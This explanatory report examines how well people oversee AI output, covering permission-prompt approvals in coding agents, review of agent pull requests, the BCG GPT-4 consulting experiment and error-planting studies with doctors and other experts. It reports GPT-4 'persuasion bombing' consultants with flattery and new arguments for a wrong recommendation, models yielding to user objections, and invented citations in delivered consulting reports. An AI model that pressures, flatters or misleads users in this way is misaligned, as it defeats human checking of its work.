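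Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption. It published the 97% figure in the announcement that argued for replacing manual approval, and a high rate of apparently reflexive clicking helps support that argument. Outsiders can't check the figure because the logs are private.

Public records of agent sessions exist but are much smaller. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions, which covered 707 code repositories by September 2026. It labels three kinds of user pushback: correcting the agent, rejecting its work, and reporting that the output is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's correction. A user can object in conversation and still approve each edit, so the approval rate for permission prompts may understate how often people disagree with an agent.

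### Approving less, interrupting more

In the February 2026 autonomy study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. This share rose with experience, to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

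Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less often.

The rise in interruptions may have other causes. The company acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Its default settings at the time also started everyone on manual approval, so people who changed the setting could only move toward more autonomy. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

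Many interruptions are unrelated to errors. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had already received enough help. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, those users interrupted to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

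Fewer interventions can also be a sign that the agent has improved. Among the company's own staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The median agent turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch. Longer turns are harder to monitor, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The logs do not record whether anyone was watching.

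A permission prompt can stop an action before it happens, but an interruption usually comes after the agent has started. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for step-by-step approval for most actions, such as editing a file that the user can restore, but a poor one for the small share that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer database.

Complex work also seems to get less human oversight in the study's data on agents that customers built themselves. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds.

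Interviews and surveys suggest that developers oversee agents in several ways. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners who set limits in advance, watch the agent work or review the results afterward, and warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that developers who review code carefully are not necessarily as careful when approving an agent's actions, so later review may not make up for careless approvals.

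The evidence is more consistent with a shift toward monitoring than with a general loss of interest. It does not show that people who monitor an agent catch as many errors as people who approve each step.

### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

Open-source projects handle pull requests in public, so anyone can check their merge rates. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The median time to merge was similar, at 1.23 and 1.04 hours respectively.

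Much larger samples come from *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Researchers often restrict it to projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) to exclude toy projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined Python projects that met this threshold. These projects merged 77% of the 9,428 agent pull requests that they either merged or closed, but the rate varied widely between agents.

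| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

*Merge rates in popular Python projects, calculated from the counts of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues.*

Codex accounts for almost two-thirds of this sample, and without it the overall merge rate would be about 55%. Other subsets of the same dataset also have lower merge rates. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports 61% for projects with at least 500 stars. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which excludes Codex, found that projects rejected 46% of the agents' bug fixes.

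Differences in merge rates between agents may partly reflect when their pull requests are opened, not just the quality of their code. GitHub's Copilot agent opens a pull request as soon as a developer assigns it a task, so its failed attempts count as rejections. A developer using Claude Code can discard bad work before opening a pull request, so the merge rate for Claude Code leaves out work rejected at that stage.

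Merge rates also vary with who submits the pull request. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the main predictor of merging for both human and agent work. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 55% of the pull requests submitted by an agent's own account and, by the study's counts, 81% of those that a person submitted after working with an agent. The rate for people working without an agent was 83%.

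Projects also reject pull requests for many reasons other than mistakes. Watanabe and colleagues found that 64% of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests were rejected without explanation. In 12% of cases the team had solved the problem another way, and in 5% the developer had only wanted to run automated tests. Technical faults explained 4%, although some of the unexplained rejections may also have involved faults. One reviewer complained that a change contained "some hallucinations" and broke the user interface.

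### Changes merged as the agent wrote them

A merged pull request may differ a good deal from the agent's first version. Watanabe and colleagues found that 54.9% of merged Claude Code pull requests had no revisions after submission, compared with 58.5% of those made without the agent. Among those that were revised, bug fixes were the most common kind of revision (47.7%), so people caught at least some errors before merging.

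*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,581 pull requests by the Copilot agent from August to November 2025. Projects merged 69% of them. In 58% of cases, nobody asked the agent for further work. When people did ask, it was usually only once or twice, and the agent did most of its work in its first attempt.

Projects merged 78% of the pull requests where someone had asked for changes and 62% of those where nobody had. The requests may have improved the code, but developers may also have spent their time only on pull requests that were already promising.

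Among the merged pull requests where nobody had asked for changes, 62% also contained no edits by the developer. About 1,700 pull requests, roughly a third of all those merged, were therefore merged as the agent had written them. Reviewers may still have read them and found nothing wrong.

### How closely people review agents' work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. AI tools had reviewed most of the rest without any human reviewer.

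In projects that had both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agent ones and 35% of the human ones had no recorded review. The study counted a human reviewer on about 30% of the agent pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The high overall figure therefore seems to have a lot to do with the kinds of project that use agents heavily.

About 26% of human reviewers' comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues caution against treating review counts as a measure of human oversight. Even their category for genuine human review includes comments as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

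Gao and colleagues report a much larger gap. Among merged pull requests that people made with an agent, 79% had no comment or review from any other person, compared with 20% of those made without AI. But when an agent's own account submitted the pull request, the share was under 2%.

Some of this contrast comes from who counts as the author. The developer directing an agent counts as an outside reviewer when the agent submits the pull request, but when the developer submits it, their own comments don't count, even if they checked every line. The 79% figure therefore shows that often no second person reviewed the pull request, though the developer may still have read the code.

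The low level of review is more worrying among newcomers. People with no earlier code in the project submitted most of the pull requests made with an agent, and 87% of those that were merged had no outside comment or review, compared with 23% for newcomers working without AI. Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been easy ones. They also did not link accounts belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may have been established developers.

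Other evidence suggests that projects choose which changes to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates the share of unreviewed merges for each project separately, so that a few very busy projects don't dominate. The median share was close to zero for both agent and human pull requests. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This may be because maintainers spend their time on the riskier changes.

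Reviewers who engage with AI-generated code may work harder on it. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that light review is not letting many more errors through, but such comparisons can count only the bugs that somebody has found, and the agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined work.

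Agents also increase the amount of code that people have to review. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. It estimates that engineers who adopted the tools merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), with no clear sign of the effect fading. If a team's pull requests rose by 24% and its reviewing hours stayed the same, each pull request would get about 19% less review time.

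The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their study. They did not measure what share of pull requests engineers rejected or how carefully colleagues read them. They also note that counting merged pull requests can miss declines in quality, such as more complicated code.

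## The consulting experiment: following AI advice on a task it gets wrong

Usage records rarely show whether a suggestion was right. An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, partly avoids this problem because the researchers gave some consultants a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. The experiment ran in May and June 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable language model available. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released as a working paper in September 2023.

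The 758 participants were volunteers, mostly early in their careers, and made up about 7% of the firm's individual-contributor consultants. The researchers randomly gave 385 of them a series of product-development tasks and 373 a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. Within each group, the researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

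The firm rewarded participants for doing well, but not for finishing early. Everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5% of performers, earned a credit toward their annual bonus, and the firm told supervisors who was in the top 20%.

### Eighteen tasks that suited GPT-4

The product-development group had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The work had 18 tasks, including listing ten ideas, dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. GPT-4 was good at all of them. Consultants who had it completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored their answers 30% higher than those of the group without AI, or 34% higher if those consultants had also seen the overview.

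To measure retention, the researchers compared each submitted answer with the GPT-4 response it most resembled and counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other. The retention score is

retention = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the consultant submitted the response exactly as GPT-4 wrote it. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by changing a few words. Most participants with GPT-4 kept a very large share of its text, and those who had seen the overview kept more.

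Consultants with high retention may still have been thinking about their answers, since someone could spend twenty minutes refining a response through repeated prompts and then paste in the final version unchanged. Answers with higher retention also tended to get better scores on these tasks, so accepting nearly everything GPT-4 wrote about shoes was, on average, a good decision.

### A case chosen to defeat GPT-4

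The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with one brand each for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words recommending one brand and suggesting ways to improve it.

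The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed what its figures meant. A consultant who read the two together could work out the right brand. GPT-4 tended to recommend a wrong one, even when the researchers gave it the instructions, the data and the interviews.

The researchers adapted the case from those BCG uses in job interviews. They needed several attempts to devise a task that consultants would reliably get right and GPT-4 would get wrong. The results therefore show what can happen when consultants face such a task, but not how often they face one.

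The mistakes in the experiment were GPT-4's own rather than planted, and participants saw them as they would in ordinary use. This makes the experiment more realistic, but also makes it harder to tell exactly what each person accepted.

BCG consultants graded each recommendation as right or wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages and group sizes.

| Condition | Consultants | Right | Wrong | Share right | Average time |
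|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 109 | 20 | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 84 | 35 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with overview | 125 | 75 | 50 | 60.0% | 26 minutes |

*Results on the business case in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues.*

Overall, 65.2% of the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of those without AI, a difference of 19 percentage points. The article's abstract says people using AI were "19% less likely" to produce correct solutions, and many accounts repeat the phrase, but the relative drop is 23%. The article's discussion section correctly gives the difference as 19 percentage points.

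The effect looks larger when measured by errors. Without AI, 15.5% of consultants recommended a wrong brand, and with it 34.8% did, more than twice as many. Access to GPT-4 reduced accuracy on this case more than inexperience did, by about 19 points compared with about 12 points for consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less, relative to longer-serving colleagues.

### The effect of the prompting overview

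People who had seen the overview did worst, although it was meant to help them use the tool well. They scored 10.6 points lower than people who used GPT-4 without the overview, but the evidence for this gap is weaker than the evidence for the harm from GPT-4 itself. If the overview had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

If the effect is real, the overview may have made consultants trust GPT-4 more, giving them less reason to go back to the interview notes. They also kept more of GPT-4's text on the shoe tasks, which fits this explanation, but they may have done so because they wrote better prompts and got text they were happier to keep. Better prompts could do harm on the business case if they produced a more convincing argument for the wrong brand.

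The overview group also finished about five minutes sooner than the other GPT-4 group and eleven minutes sooner than the group without AI. They may have spent less time on analysis, which would have left them less time to notice what the interviews implied. But GPT-4 also speeds up memo writing, which could explain the shorter total.

The videos and documents focused on using the model effectively. The experiment did not include a course on checking the model's conclusions against the source material, which might have had a different effect.

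### Well-argued memos with the wrong answer

The researchers also had BCG consultants and business students score each memo from 1 to 10 for how coherent and persuasive it was. These graders did not know which brand was right. Memos written without AI averaged 5.9, compared with 6.9 for those written with GPT-4 and 7.3 for those written with GPT-4 and the overview.

GPT-4 raised the scores of memos that recommended a wrong brand as well as those that recommended the right one. Consultants who chose a wrong brand averaged 5.3 without AI. GPT-4 added an estimated 1.4 points for those given the overview and 1.8 for those not given it. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 therefore averaged roughly 7, higher than the average of about 6 for right memos written without AI.

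Only 20 people without AI chose a wrong brand, so the estimate is rough. These people may also have been weaker analysts than those who chose wrongly with GPT-4, many of whom would probably have solved the case on their own. Part of the gap in scores could therefore reflect the writers' ability rather than GPT-4's prose.

Even so, the scores suggest that a manager can't identify bad recommendations by the quality of the argument. A manager who reviewed these memos without reopening the spreadsheet and the interviews would have had little basis for spotting the wrong ones, and might have preferred some of them.

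### What the experiment implies about acceptance

The 34.8% rate of wrong recommendations does not measure how often consultants followed wrong suggestions. Some would have chosen a wrong brand without AI, as 15.5% of the group without it did. The consultants also did not all receive the same advice, because each wrote their own prompts. GPT-4 may have recommended the right brand to some of them, perhaps after they pointed it to a passage in the interviews.

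The follow rate depends on how many people received wrong advice. Let q be the share of consultants to whom GPT-4 recommended a wrong brand, and suppose the rest went wrong as often as people without AI. If b is the follow rate, then

0.348 = qb + (1 − q) × 0.155

and so

b = [0.348 − (1 − q) × 0.155]/q

| Share of consultants who received wrong advice | Implied follow rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35% |
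| 75% | 41% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 25% | 93% |

*Follow rates on wrong advice consistent with the results of the business case.*

The results by condition are compatible with a wide range of follow rates, depending on how many consultants received wrong advice. If GPT-4 gave everyone the wrong brand, about a third of the consultants ended up with a wrong answer and two-thirds resisted, a much better result than the 80% follow rate that Shaw and Nave found on reasoning problems. If only a quarter received wrong advice, nearly all of them followed it. The first case is closer to what the researchers intended, since they chose the task because GPT-4 failed at it.

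BCG's platform recorded every prompt and response, so the researchers could in principle work out what GPT-4 recommended to each consultant and whether the consultant submitted it. Even then, they could not fully distinguish consultants who followed GPT-4 from those who agreed with it independently, because consultants did not commit to a brand before they opened GPT-4.

Random assignment made the groups otherwise alike, and nearly everyone who had GPT-4 used it (97.6% of participants across both sets of tasks), so access to the tool caused the extra wrong recommendations. The net effect was about one fewer correct answer for every five consultants with access. GPT-4 may have misled more people than that, because it may also have helped some who would otherwise have failed.

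Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the losses to overreliance and compare it to "falling asleep at the wheel", a phrase from Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment with recruiters. Consultants did not have to use GPT-4's output to complete the task, which supports this reading. But they may instead have read the output carefully and been persuaded by a plausible argument. Inattention and persuasion call for different remedies, and data on correct answers alone can't be used to distinguish them.

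A consultant can also keep the model's text without following its advice. One chose a brand first, then gave GPT-4 the supporting facts and asked it to write the memo to the chief executive. That memo could have a retention score close to 1 even though its recommendation came entirely from the consultant. The researchers call people who divide the work this way "centaurs", and those who work with the model at every step "cyborgs".

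The researchers say AI's abilities have a "jagged frontier", meaning that AI may do well on one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. They argue that strong performance on some tasks makes failures on neighboring ones more dangerous. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because different people worked on the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 did well, and the Kleding case.

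### Consultants who challenged the model

Some consultants did question GPT-4's advice on the case. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues analyzed their conversations in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025). When the consultants asked for clarification, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed, GPT-4 typically argued harder for its original recommendation, according to Walsh's article from MIT's business school, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

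Randazzo and colleagues describe three stages in GPT-4's responses to challenges, a pattern they call "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies combined more kinds of appeal, including claims to credibility, new comparisons of the data and language that presented the exchange as a partnership.

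Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI's *is ai persuasion bombing you* also reports 244 consultants, and 132 attempts to validate the model's output.

The figures of 244 and 72 probably describe different groups. On the business case, 119 consultants had GPT-4 alone and 125 had GPT-4 and the overview, for a total of 244. The 72 would then be the ones who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, averaging just under two attempts each. The prompt count also fits this reading, since 4,339 prompts come to about 18 each for 244 people, which is reasonable for a task that took around half an hour, but 60 each for 72 people, or one every 30 seconds.

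If so, about 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never challenged it in the conversation, though this doesn't necessarily mean they checked its advice poorly. Of the 244 consultants, 159 chose the right brand, so even if all 72 challengers were among them, at least 87 people reached the right answer without disputing anything with GPT-4. They may have received good advice, or they may have read the interviews, formed their own view and ignored the model's recommendation, which a chat log would not record.

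The study examined GPT-4's replies, and their effect on the consultants is less clear. To show that challenging the model made people more likely to accept its errors, researchers would have to compare the final recommendations of similar people who did and did not challenge it. Consultants who challenged it might have done better than those who didn't, despite the extra arguments they read.

In the main experiment, almost two-thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right. The results do not support a claim as broad as that of Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, who told Walsh that the whole "human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of relying on a person to check AI output.

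The classification of the replies is also open to dispute. When a consultant asks GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, a table of supporting figures is an ordinary answer as well as a persuasive one. The education technology writer Stephen Downes similarly objects that language models respond as people do when told to validate an answer.

Other research has found nearly the opposite problem, in which language models defer to users. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how often models abandoned an answer when a user disputed it. When the user gave a fully reasoned rebuttal, the models sided with the user 56% of the time on average. The share was 36% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for its smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano. With one casual style of objection, the average was 84.5%.

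The difference may come from the models, the tasks or the way people objected. A user who proposes a specific alternative gives the model something to agree with, while a consultant who only asks whether the analysis is sound does not. Whether a model defends its wrong answers or gives in to most objections, questioning it is a poor way to check its work, because its response is not evidence of who is right.

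In the Kleding case, every consultant had the interview notes, which contained the evidence against the wrong brand. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the conversation, training people to recognize persuasive tactics, and using separate AI systems to criticize the first one's output.

### An old model and a single right answer

Downes also objects that the persuasion study used a 2023 model and that its case may have no correct answer. Both objections apply to the main experiment as well.

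Business questions often have several defensible answers, and Kleding is a fictional brand, so nobody can test a recommendation by investing in it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues maintain that this case nevertheless has an objectively correct recommendation. To check the grading, they also had GPT-4 mark the answers, and it agreed with the human graders more than 97% of the time. That shows the marking was consistent, but graders using the same answer key can agree even if the key is wrong.

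The consultants' own answers are better evidence. Working alone, 84.5% of them chose the same one of three brands, which would be very unlikely if the materials supported all three about equally. Even if the official answer is wrong, access to GPT-4 moved many consultants away from the answer they would otherwise have given.

The age of the model matters more, because everyone used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a new model can bring any given task within AI's abilities, but they did not rerun the case on later models. Current models are much better at combining a spreadsheet with written notes, so many may well solve the case. If so, consultants who used one would probably do better than consultants working alone.

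Such a result would mean the 19-point figure is out of date, but it wouldn't show that people had become better at catching errors. To repeat the test today, researchers would need a case that current models get wrong and consultants get right, and these are harder to find than in 2023.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested only one problem that GPT-4 got wrong. The size of the effect could depend on details such as how prominently the interviews mentioned the crucial facts. If the warning had been in the first line of the notes, more consultants would presumably have noticed it. Although the 19-point estimate is reliable for this case, it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in others.

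### Errors in reports delivered to clients

Consulting firms have also delivered AI errors to clients. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte on the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. The government had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who studies health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

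Deloitte corrected the report, removing the false references and the quotation and disclosing that it had used a generative AI model. The government published the new version in October, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said its substance and recommendations had not changed.

A month later the Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, reported false citations in a health staffing plan that Deloitte had prepared for the provincial government at a cost of nearly C$1.6 million. Some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI to support a small number of citations, not to write the plan, and that the corrections did not affect the findings.

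In both cases, an outsider found the errors after the firm had delivered the work and the client had accepted it. Either at least two rounds of checking had failed or nobody had checked the references. The cases do not show which happened, and like other case records, they do not provide a rate.

AI errors that come to light are disproportionately invented sources, such as false citations in court filings, because a reader can expose them with a short search and they are hard to defend once exposed. A consultant who followed GPT-4 to the wrong Kleding brand could have submitted a memo in which every figure and interview quotation was genuine, and the client would have had to redo the analysis to find the mistake.

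## Experiments that plant errors in AI suggestions

The consulting experiment's results did not show how many people had received wrong advice. In experiments with planted errors, researchers prepare the AI's output in advance, so they know exactly which errors each person saw.

In a typical study, researchers plant errors in a few AI outputs and mix these with unaltered ones. The unaltered outputs let them count false alarms as well as misses, though few of the studies below report a false-alarm rate.

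Researchers who plant errors also don't have to find a task the AI gets wrong, so they can repeat the test as models improve. Some of the studies below instead use the AI's own mistakes, which gives researchers less control over how many there are and how hard they are to spot.

### Errors hidden in routine work

The largest of these experiments concerns permission prompts, which Claude Code users approve 97% of the time in real use. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

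Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 86.4% missed it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company did not report how often testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3%, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds, they would have been about 11 percentage points more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one overall, and only 2 points more likely after 50 prompts in a session.

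The decline looks like fatigue or habit, but it could also arise because the people who get through 50 prompts in a session are those who approve quickly from the start. The announcement does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. Testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and someone who considers the machine disposable may knowingly approve a destructive command. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the company chose commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

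Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its case for replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement does not list the commands or describe the testers' programming experience, so outsiders can't judge how easy the danger was to see. These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate for working programmers. Still, the true rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to look dependable.

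Doctors who checked draft replies to patients did better but also missed most of the errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

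In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each error. On average, a doctor missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor fixed all four. The doctors caught the most dangerous error least often, with only 5 flagging the child's emergency.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without editing it. So another four to eight edited each of these drafts but left the error in.

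Afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The patients were fictional and the sample was small, so the two-thirds figure is only a rough guide to what happens in practice.

### Wrong diagnoses

Language models can also mislead doctors trained to question them. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, while the other half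 had access to a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

Doctors given the original AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These scores are not miss rates, because doctors earned half marks for a reasonable alternative to the best diagnosis, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath. The averages also cover all six cases, although only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the leading-diagnosis score by about 29 points on the cases where they appeared. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected nobody else,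 they lowered the score among those who consulted it by about 41 points.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done with none.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors reach the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see it and 38.8% of those where they couldn't. The 55.8% rate therefore greatly overstates the assistant's influence, which was about 17 percentage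 points and not statistically significant.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw an AI system's answers and cited sources, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answers. The researchers did not plant the AI's mistakes. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these (35%).

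Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no supporting source. This difference doesn't establish that citations cause people to accept errors, because the researchers did not assign citations at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been readier to judge that a source supported it.

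The way an AI presents its diagnosis may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from descriptions and scans, most of them with advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time, and those who also saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. The rate was 63% to 80% among radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with the wrong one first.

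Part of this gap may exist because the groups faced different sets of errors. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it ranked five possible diagnoses, and four when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists may also have reached some of the wrong diagnoses on their own. The experiment is better evidence that follow rates vary widely among specialists than that ranked lists double those rates.

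### People who knew the AI could be wrong

In the studies by Dong and colleagues and by Virk and Liu, researchers told participants in advance that the AI made mistakes. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong and told them to "verify, don't copy".

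The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points, and kept 26 of these for the analysis after confirming from the video that they were wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores. By the formulas given earlier, discrimination was 34 percentage points and sensitivity was about 1.1, so the experts could tell correct scores from wrong ones, but not reliably.

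Larger errors were easier to catch. Experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on the 1-to-5 scale. They were somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

The 56% miss rate overstates the harm the errors did. Experts revised their own score in only 21% of the cases where they saw a planted error, so the errors can have distorted at most about a fifth of their final scores. Committing to a score first probably helped. Clinicians defer more to an AI's suggestion when they see it before forming their own view, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

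Scores for teaching quality are partly subjective, and the experts agreed only moderately when they worked alone. One researcher set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments. However, the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores hardly changed when Dong and colleagues used the experts' own average scores as the reference instead.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave people even more encouragement to find flaws. Ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development reviewed eight AI-generated analyses of a fictional television company's sales. They saw a plain-language account of the method and results, but not the code. Each task came with a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes. Reviewers were paid $8, and the best three earned a $6 bonus. Every analysis had at least one flaw, and all the flaws were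 the model's own rather than planted.

Participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Many of the flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. For example, most participants did not notice that the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. When the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten pointed this out.

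In a second survey, with 18 new participants, the researchers laid out the AI's method in clear steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing task in this form caught the flaw. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because the technical alternatives distracted them. These groups are too small to show which format is better.

Virk and Liu give no overall miss rate. One would be hard to interpret because their list of flaws included any valid objections the participants raised. Participants also raised mistaken objections, such as a manager's complaint that the AI should have used more data to test a model than to train it, but the researchers did not calculate a false-alarm rate.

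### Security flaws in AI-assisted code

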